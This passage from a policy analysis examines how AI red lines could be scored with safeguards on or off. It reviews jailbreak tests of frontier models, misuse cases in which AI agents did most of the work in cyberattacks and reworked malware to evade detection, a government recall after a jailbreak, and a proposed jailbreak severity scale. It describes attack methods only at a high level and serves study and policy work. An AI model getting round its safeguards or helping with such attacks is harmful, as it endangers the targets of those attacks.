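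Another objection is that one good score is enough. If tests show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the developer already has a reasonable safety case and could spend the money for further tests elsewhere. Bowen and colleagues reply that the second score helps with planning for later models. That seems like good advice for developers, but it is a weak reason to require both scores by law. A regulator could require the full set of safeguard tests only when a model comes near the threshold.

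Bowen and colleagues also concede two limits. First, a helpful-only version of a model is an especially attractive target for theft, so making one for testing can add to the risk. Second, their scheme covers people misusing a model but not harm that a model does on its own initiative. The Beijing red line on cyberattacks covers autonomous attacks regardless of who wanted them, so a regulator would have to test more than the safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for separate safeguards against a misaligned model.

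### Who decides what risk is acceptable

The most serious weakness is in the second score. A developer can measure a model's ability fairly objectively, then decide for itself that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's leadership makes that decision, with oversight from a board committee. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. The companies tended to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

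These percentages measure what companies have written down, and a company may manage risk better than its documents suggest. The researchers also had to use judgement in scoring, and they acknowledge that low marks may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low marks. Written limits matter a great deal for a halt trigger because nobody can enforce a limit that a company has never stated.

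Stelling and colleagues describe a remedy that fits the two scores well. A developer would state the probability and severity of harm it will tolerate, then set pairs of thresholds in advance. If a model's ability reaches one level, its safeguards must reach a corresponding level, or the developer pauses. Heron's standards work this way, except that the agreement, rather than the company, sets them.

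Competition gives companies a reason to set such standards low. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI would have to publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions limit what OpenAI can do, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

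Supporters of recording both scores can answer that an outside body should set the standard and judge the results. Besides access to unmitigated models, Bowen and colleagues want government institutes to receive confidential test results and publish summaries. They point out that Article 92 of the AI Act already lets European authorities evaluate models directly, with access to source code where necessary. OpenAI has also moved some way towards shared rules. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants all developers to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of agreed thresholds before going further. It left open the exact threshold and how to pass the first check.

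An outside body would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and experts would disagree about the limit. But it could publish the limit before anyone knew which company would fail, and it would not lose revenue by enforcing it. It would also have to work quickly. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after being unable to rule out Critical ability in the model, and an inspector's 500-hour jailbreak test would have taken most of that time.

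## How well safeguards resist deliberate attack

A score with safeguards on is of little use if a determined attacker can bypass them within a few hours. Most public evidence on how well safeguards resist attack dates from 2026 and concerns cyberattacks, and much of it comes from developers or testers they invited.

Anthropic tests its safeguards against both universal jailbreaks and task-specific ones, which get a model to complete only one forbidden task. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it expected the model's cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfect.

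### Tests of Fable 5 before launch

Anthropic based most of its tests on realistic attacks, such as exploiting a flaw, writing ransomware or taking over a target system. It chose tasks that the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. If an attacker failed to get Fable 5 to complete one, the safeguards were probably the reason, not a lack of skill.

For the largest test, Anthropic worked with the security company Gray Swan to run a bug bounty, a contest that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. By 5 June the public contest had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic thinks took around 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Two people or teams each bypassed the safeguards on a single task. In both cases the task was one of the simpler ones that also have legitimate uses, and the attack had to be tailored to the question.

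These participants attacked Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. The safeguards were very similar, with the same classifier but a probe trained on Opus 4.8. A smaller private contest did use Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. Anthropic acknowledges that participants could not automate their attacks through direct access to the model, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Identity checks and a short run also limited the number of attempts on Fable 5. The 100,000 attempts in the public contest's 1,000 hours average 36 seconds each, so most were probably quick.

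Anthropic's automated attacker had fewer of these handicaps. It was a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 that could run the target model for up to 400 turns on each task, and could go back or start again after a block. It completed 5% of the tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, both with their default safeguards. Anthropic did not consider the 5% a significant weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

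This is the clearest comparison in the June card because the same attacker targeted all three models. But part of the gap comes from policy, since Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8 to vetted security workers for some of the tasks that Fable 5 blocks. The attacker was also an older model with a fixed budget, and a newer model might do better.

The UK AI Security Institute had more success. It tested the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and within a few hours had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to take several harmful steps in a row with software tools. They could not reliably get it to complete a long attack, and were still modifying their method when Fable 5 went on sale.

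The AI Security Institute described these results as interim. It had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks, so it cautioned against using the hours its attack took to rank Fable 5 against other models. As of late October, its blog listed no follow-up on these safeguards, so it is unclear whether the attack would have worked on long tasks with another week of effort, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

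Several private firms also tested the safeguards, mostly on the Opus 4.8 stand-in. Trajectory Labs found one way to make the stand-in exploit a flaw in Firefox, and needed five days to adapt the attack to the launch version. It spent roughly another five days looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, though it got some answers to single questions. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to produce ransomware and failed. Another partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5 itself, and the model complied with none of its single-question cyber requests. This is good evidence that the safeguards resist known attacks, but not that they resist new ones, since the institute broke through on single questions within hours.

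### Tests after launch

Within days of Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

Franco, who heads a security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran a larger independent test the same month, described in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026). He used hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to get the two models to fulfil 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and a panel of three other models checked every apparent success. Both models resisted most of the attacks, but Franco concluded that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". The study covers many kinds of harm, while Fable 5's extra classifiers cover only a few, so the overall result partly reflects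 ordinary refusal training and is less informative about weapons and cyberattacks.

In September, Anthropic repeated its automated attack with a revised set of tasks and eight runs per model, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. It had no evidence that either model had a jailbreak it would rate critical, the top grade on its severity scale.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that in one case the model had only found and patched a flaw, which its policy allows. Six others produced no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers got an exploit, but only by using a second, less capable model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced similar results unaided. It doesn't report testing this, and without such a test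 it is hard to tell how much Fable 5.1 contributed.

Gray Swan also tried an automated attacker on Fable 5.1. The attacker got useful information for 2 of 200 questions, both of which had legitimate uses. It produced no working exploit for any of 24 pieces of code with known flaws.

### Comparing developers

FAR.AI, the research organisation that helped convene the Beijing meeting, tested four companies' models under the same conditions and published the results in July as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It used an automated toolkit to send several hundred thousand prompts about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, then estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find one.

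FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its method would probably cost more than $14,000. It broke the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for under $300 each. For Grok, an attack that worked in every domain cost $58 to develop, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24.

The dollar figures measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak with one set of tools, and are not market prices. FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort, but found that for some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. It also held some attacks back, so a good result does not prove that a model is safe. A bad result is more conclusive, because all the weaknesses FAR.AI found belonged to known classes of attack for which defences already exist.

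OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the same month, makes the ranking at the top look less certain. The UK AI Security Institute attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI tried to fix the weaknesses found after each one. In every round the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours, and some worked on long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI had reproduced and countered the specific jailbreaks by launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

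Unlike an ordinary attacker, the institute could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. FAR.AI did not claim to have such access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are compatible because the product took substantial resources to break with a standard toolkit but little time for experts who could see how its defences worked.

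Money alone may not help an attacker much. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Even at a dollar an hour, that would cost 50 times FAR.AI's $14,000. The best attack OpenAI found succeeded on 10% of tasks in CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known software flaws, and on none after OpenAI added defences. Skill and inside knowledge seem to have mattered more than computing power, which is worrying if the attacker is an intelligence service or a former employee.

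Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets a newer model to help with chemical or biological weapons. The last column of the table converts the biological figure, p, into the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰, assuming the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical, one attempt | Biological, one attempt | Biological, at least one break in 50 |
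|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 96% |

Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may notice an account that keeps asking about pathogens. But an attacker who can keep trying is likely to get some harmful output from any of these models. One successful attempt yields far less than a complete weapon design, so the table shows the chance of such output rather than the chance of a catastrophe.

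Gray Swan also held a public contest from 16 to 27 November, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's figures are the best record of change over time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, described a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given the same month, the head of the institute's red team said the earlier model took roughly 10 minutes to jailbreak and the later one roughly 7 hours.

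The gain came from companies' investment in defences against some dangerous requests, and others remained much easier to get through. The institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Among the latest models from different companies, this took about 30 minutes for some and about five hours for others.

The time needed to develop a jailbreak does not seem to have risen much since then. In the spring of 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked. The institute later broke GPT-5.6's safeguards, often within hours. It had different access in each test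 and attacked different domains, so these times do not show a clear trend. Fable 5 may be an exception, since the institute had no reliable jailbreak for long tasks after more than two days.

Safeguards that now take hours to break instead of minutes are more effective against people who give up easily, but a government or an organised criminal group can readily spare a working day to break them.

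### Misuse on record

Developers' reports on misuse show some of what attackers have done outside tests. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, for espionage while its safeguards were on. Anthropic described the operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). AI CERTs reports that Anthropic found Claude Code had carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, and that some researchers urged caution because there had been little independent validation.

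Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this way of working has since spread to every kind of attacker the company investigates. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking group that Anthropic links to state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries and drone manufacturers. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government authority.

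Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment. One of them extracted sign-in credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, the attackers stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A developer that closes an account after misuse may therefore be closing a victim's account.

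Anthropic says it disrupted all these operations, but in several of them the thieves already had the data. Its monitoring worked more by investigating misuse after it happened than by blocking it. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody knows how many it missed.

These cases are directly relevant to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks. Commercially available models weaker than Mythos 5 carried out most of the work in attacks that caused serious harm, with their safeguards on. Humans still chose the targets and reviewed what the models stole, so under a strict reading of "autonomously", the models arguably did not cross the line. On that reading, human involvement, rather than safeguards, kept the models from crossing it.

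All the cyber cases in the September report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The only misuse it found on those models was a case of distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model to copy its abilities. This fits the test results and is consistent with stronger safeguards pushing attackers towards other models. But Fable 5 was on sale for less than three months of the period, and the report would not include any jailbreak that escaped Anthropic's monitoring.

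There is less evidence on biology. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) described a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the ability of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to spread and to evade the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request, although the company acknowledged that such research could also lead to better vaccines. Such a block counts as a success only if the applicant was dangerous, which may not be clear from the request alone.

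### From leaks to exploits

A simple calculation connects the tests of safeguards to the tests of ability. It starts from the two Firefox scores, 88.4% for the model without safeguards and 8.8% for Opus 4.8, which takes over blocked requests. If a share *b* of attempts gets past the safeguards, then:

expected success = b × 88.4% + (1 − b) × 8.8%

With no leaks, the result is 8.8%. It rises to about 12.8% if the leak rate b is 5%, the share of tasks that Anthropic's automated attacker completed. Each further percentage point of leaks adds about 0.8 points. On this measure, safeguards that stop 95% of attempts remove most of the difference between the two models.

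The formula assumes that a jailbroken model is as capable as one with no safeguards. OpenAI's tests support this, since GPT-5.6 Sol with blocking turned off solved 83.0% of CyberGym tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The formula also assumes that blocked users get Opus 4.8's full capability, which probably overstates what they get because Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards. The 5% comes from tasks that are shorter and simpler than writing a Firefox exploit. The 12.8% is therefore an illustration, not an estimate of what Fable 5's users can achieve.

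A more serious problem is that b varies greatly from one attacker to the next. Suppose five of 100 attackers have a universal jailbreak and the other 95 have no jailbreak. The average success rate is still 12.8%, but the 95 succeed 8.8% of the time and the five succeed 88.4% of the time, since b is close to 1 for anyone with a universal jailbreak until the developer patches it. Gray Swan's November contest showed some of this pattern. Nearly three quarters of the participants never broke a model, while the 1,179 who did averaged 133 breaks each.

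Averaging over time hides the danger too. Suppose a universal jailbreak works for three days a year and the safeguards are perfect the rest of the year. Then b averages 0.8% over the year, and the formula gives an expected success rate of about 9.5%, barely above Opus 4.8's rate. But an attacker who makes 20 attempts a day during those three days can expect about 53 working exploits, compared with about five from Opus 4.8. If the jailbreak is public, many people can do this at once.

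Patching a jailbreak stops further use of it but does not take back the exploits an attacker has already obtained. A single successful jailbreak may be enough to obtain a weapon design. A regulator would therefore learn less from a system's average leak rate than from how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak, how long it keeps working, and how much an attacker can finish in that time.

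### What the attacks mean for scoring

The UK institute's experts have found some way past every system they tested, which supports scoring models with safeguards off. OpenAI's figures also suggest that a jailbreak can leave nearly all of a model's ability intact. A score with safeguards off therefore better predicts what attackers that skilled can get a model to do. It poorly predicts what most people can do with the model, because it leaves out the difference between Grok 4.5, whose safeguards against cyberattacks cost $24 to bypass, and Fable 5, whose safeguards withstood everything FAR.AI tried.

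That gap is the best evidence for scoring the system that users can access. Safeguards can make misuse much harder, the better ones are already in commercial use, and the attackers Anthropic caught were using its less protected models. But GPT-5.6 Sol did very well in one respectable test and badly in another, so an agreement to score systems with safeguards on would also have to specify the attacker, including their skill, time and knowledge of the defences.

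Keeping both scores lets a regulator consider differences between developers' safeguards without assuming that any safeguard will last. Whether a developer passes then depends heavily on the details of the test. Under the invented standard for the model Heron, safeguards pass if experts find no universal jailbreak in 500 hours. GPT-5.6 would have failed in every round of the institute's testing, unless the rule gave OpenAI time to patch. It is less clear whether Fable 5 would have passed. Its public bounty lasted about twice the 500 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, but most participants were not the institute's experts, and all of them attacked a stand-in. If the same agreement had relied on FAR.AI's toolkit with a limit of $1,000, Anthropic and OpenAI would both have passed in July, and Google and xAI would have failed.

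## The US order of June 2026 against Fable 5

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it because of a jailbreak. No law or agreement specified how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify this, and Anthropic and the government gave very different accounts of how serious this one was.

### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had told the government about the launch several times without hearing an objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report describing how its researchers had got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

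Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the bypass got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

On 12 June officials spent hours trying without success to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 that afternoon the company received a directive from the Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night, having realised that the models would have to go offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's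 top AI models were revived* (2026).

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had resolved the problem. The same official said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA) rejected the company's first changes as inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

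On 26 June, Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July.

### The two accounts

The directive gave no details of the danger, so outsiders have had to piece together the government's case from a social media post and remarks by unnamed officials. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the post, by David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had got through the guardrails between Fable and the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He considered a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon serious almost by definition.

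Anthropic responded the day it received the directive, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, calling the jailbreak narrow and saying that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had argued this in calls with officials before the directive arrived, but the officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Anthropic later published test results in which Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

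Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had gotten the kind of help from an AI model that people need to defend software. Other cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same issue.

The public evidence on Amazon's report favours Anthropic. Its comparison with weaker models is a simple test that others could repeat, and the outside experts broadly agreed with it. But Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and the comparison covers only that report. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, reports that officials heard researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model. It describes the severity as still contested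 in late June. An official told Axios that the government had also run its own tests, but gave no results.

CAISI's opinion of the safeguards is hard to establish. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", but an unnamed official says CAISI rejected the first fixes. Both accounts could be true, because safeguards can be strong overall and still have the one gap the government wanted closed.

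The news outlet Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. That would help explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, whose approved users did not need to bypass the cyber safeguards because these were already lifted for them. Anthropic responded that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

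### Ability, failure or uplift

The government could have been judging what the underlying model can do, whether a safeguard had failed, or how much the failure would help an attacker, but its actions do not completely fit any of the three.

The directive's wording suggests that the government was concerned with the models' underlying ability. It named both models and, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes, targeted the models themselves rather than particular outputs. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. But the underlying model was as capable on 9 June, when the government let the launch go ahead, as it was three days later. Its ability was still the same on 1 July, when only a filter had changed.

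A failed safeguard explains the timing better, since the order followed a bypass and ended with a patch. But a worse failure on a weaker model, GPT-5.5, had not led to an order. The UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours that spring, and the model stayed on sale.

If the government had been judging uplift, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models should have settled the matter, unless officials had evidence they have not published. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked whether the capability was unique to this model and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

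The government seems to have considered both a model's capability and whether its safeguards failed. A model as capable as Mythos could stay on sale only while its safeguards held, and officials decided case by case whether a bypass was serious enough to count as a failure. This resembles the staged halt trigger that supporters of recording both scores might propose, except that the government did not define a failed safeguard.

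Anthropic's rules show why a definition is needed. In July, Anthropic listed exploit development among the things Fable 5's cyber classifiers are meant to block. By that standard, the model probably should not have written the exploit demonstration, even though Haiku 4.5 could write it too. A safeguard can therefore fail without giving an attacker anything new. Anthropic can also change the list. By September, it was letting all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which is similar to most of what had alarmed officials in June.

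### Would the same standard halt everything?

Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers. That would be roughly true if any bypass were grounds for a recall, since the UK institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. But the government applied its standard only to models at or above the level of Mythos, which excluded Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The warning was therefore exaggerated in June, though it would become more accurate as other developers reached that level.

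The government eventually accepted imperfect safeguards. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported on 15 June that one option was to make sure the models could not be jailbroken, which may be impossible. Two weeks later, officials accepted a classifier that still occasionally lets the reported technique through. Anthropic says the information released in those cases is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

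### How the three scoring rules would have judged Fable 5

If the red line had been scored with safeguards off, Amazon's report would have been irrelevant. Regulators would have decided before 9 June whether the model crossed the line, based on results such as Mythos 5's 88.4% on the Firefox test. If it did, no classifier could have brought Fable 5 back, and the partners defending critical software would have lost Mythos 5 permanently. If it did not, both models would have stayed available throughout June.

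With safeguards on, the result would depend on what users could do with the bypass. The Beijing red line covers systems that can carry out damaging attacks by themselves. A handful of flaws and one demonstration that weaker models can reproduce fall far short of that, so on the public evidence Fable 5 would have passed. But on the night of 11 June officials could not be sure the technique would fail on harder targets, and a cautious regulator might reasonably have suspended sales for a few days to find out. This seems to be the best defence of the government's decision, though it would not by itself justify keeping the model offline for more than two weeks.

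A regulator that recorded both scores would already have required tight security because of what Mythos 5 could do. It would then have asked whether the jailbreak was universal and how quickly Anthropic could close it. Nobody has shown that it was universal, so Fable 5 would have stayed on sale. But the episode suggests short repair deadlines may be unrealistic. The invented agreement covering the model Heron gave a developer three days to close a universal jailbreak. Anthropic needed more than two weeks to satisfy the government about a narrow one, partly because several agencies had to agree.

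### The jailbreak severity scale

After the dispute, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. In early July Anthropic published a draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four criteria.

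| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
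| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the scores sets the level. Assessors may not lower the level, but they may raise it if they think the sum understates the danger, for example when a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is graded CJS-0. Based on Anthropic's test results, the Amazon bypass would be a CJS-0.

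*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of the company's worked examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. In another example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software. This would have been a serious jailbreak before the flaw became public in December 2021, but today it would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner can detect the flaw.

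An agreement lacks a way to separate trivial jailbreaks from dangerous ones, and the scale would provide one. For instance, the agreement could define safeguards as having failed if a CJS-4 jailbreak remains open after a set number of days. But the draft has several problems as a test for a red line.

Scores under the zero rule depend on how difficult the testers' tasks are. Someone who gets past a filter and asks only for easy things will get results that weaker models can match, even if the same technique would have worked on much harder requests. This was roughly the disagreement in June, when Anthropic pointed to what the bypass had produced and officials worried about what else it could produce. Assessors would need to try a new jailbreak on the hardest tasks before giving it a zero.

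The baseline also changes over time, as with any measure of marginal risk. Once an equally capable model was widely available, the rating for a complete failure of Fable 5's safeguards might drop to CJS-0. That makes sense for a company deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a red line should not become easier to comply with each time somebody else crosses it. An agreement would therefore have to fix the baseline at a particular date.

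Adding up the scores lets one criterion make up for another. Suppose an intelligence service has a secret technique that gives its experts a devastating exploit for one flaw, after a lot of skilled work. It might score 4 for capability gain and 0 for everything else. A public trick that helps slightly with a few minor attacks would get full marks for discoverability and perhaps a few points on the other criteria, so its total could be as high or higher. Assessors could raise the level of the secret technique, but then the outcome would depend on their judgement rather than the scale. The problem would be worse for weapons, where one workable design may be enough, but the draft covers only cyberattacks.

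CNAS proposed a rival set of criteria on 26 June: universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the released content is) and diffusion (how many people can get the technique). Depth, which has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Because the Beijing red line covers only autonomous attacks, a jailbreak that works only for single answers would be much weaker evidence of a breach than one that works for long tasks.

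CNAS also wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and match the response to the risk, from a patch to cutting off public access. Anthropic's draft scale does not tie any level to a recall or a halt. With an independent assessor, a fixed baseline and a measure of depth, the scale could define when a safeguard has failed. Determining whether the model was dangerous enough for the failure to matter would still require a test with safeguards off.

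### What the June orders measured

On 2 June, ten days before Commerce acted against Fable 5, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set a different policy on advanced models. It gave agencies 60 days to set up the classified cyber tests that identify "covered frontier models", and left the decision on each model to the director of the NSA. Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

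The executive order does not mention safeguards, so agencies are free to test models with them on or off, though a test of capability makes most sense with them off. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. Commerce imposed its licence requirement under export law instead, and one person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

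Export law was an awkward fit for the order. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously held that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The legal grounds Commerce cited concern emerging technologies and the risk that foreign military intelligence will use them, and they include no test of how well a safeguard has to work.

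The government intervened before the general release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it shared with officials. It had already shown the government what the models could do. The general release was delayed even though OpenAI said GPT-5.6 had its "most robust safety stack to date", which suggests that the decision depended on the model's capabilities rather than its safeguards. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and did not want it to become the default.

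Anthropic's settlement with the government comes closer to recording both scores. The company promised designated agencies early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that the agencies could test each before a broad release. The pledge was voluntary, covered only one company, and set no pass mark for either test.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison covers who would do the testing but not whether safeguards would be on or off, though what the bills regulate gives some indication.

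Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval, based on work by independent verification organisations, before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Because the approval is for release, a regulator would have good reason to consider the product's safeguards. But it could also refuse approval because of the model's ability alone, unless the rules prevented it.

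Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards. According to a summary of the July version (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the bill would require a public report on each new model's capabilities, restrictions and risk assessments. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These requirements would put some information about both the model and its safeguards on record, but they would not specify what result should stop a release.

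The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would go furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Staff may use a model before its public filters exist, so at least some of these tests would probably have to run without them. The draft would also let CAISI require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and such limits have to apply to what the model can do without filters. Decisions on public release could still take safeguards into account, so this bill would be the best suited to using scores with safeguards both on and off.

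The draft would also give the government a clearer power to do what it did to Fable 5. Jacobs describes an emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A narrow bypass that adds nothing to existing tools would probably not meet that description, but a universal jailbreak of a model like Mythos 5 might. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. During that time, officials could again have to decide whether a broken safeguard justified a recall without a standard from the regulator.

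## Theft, vetted access and internal use

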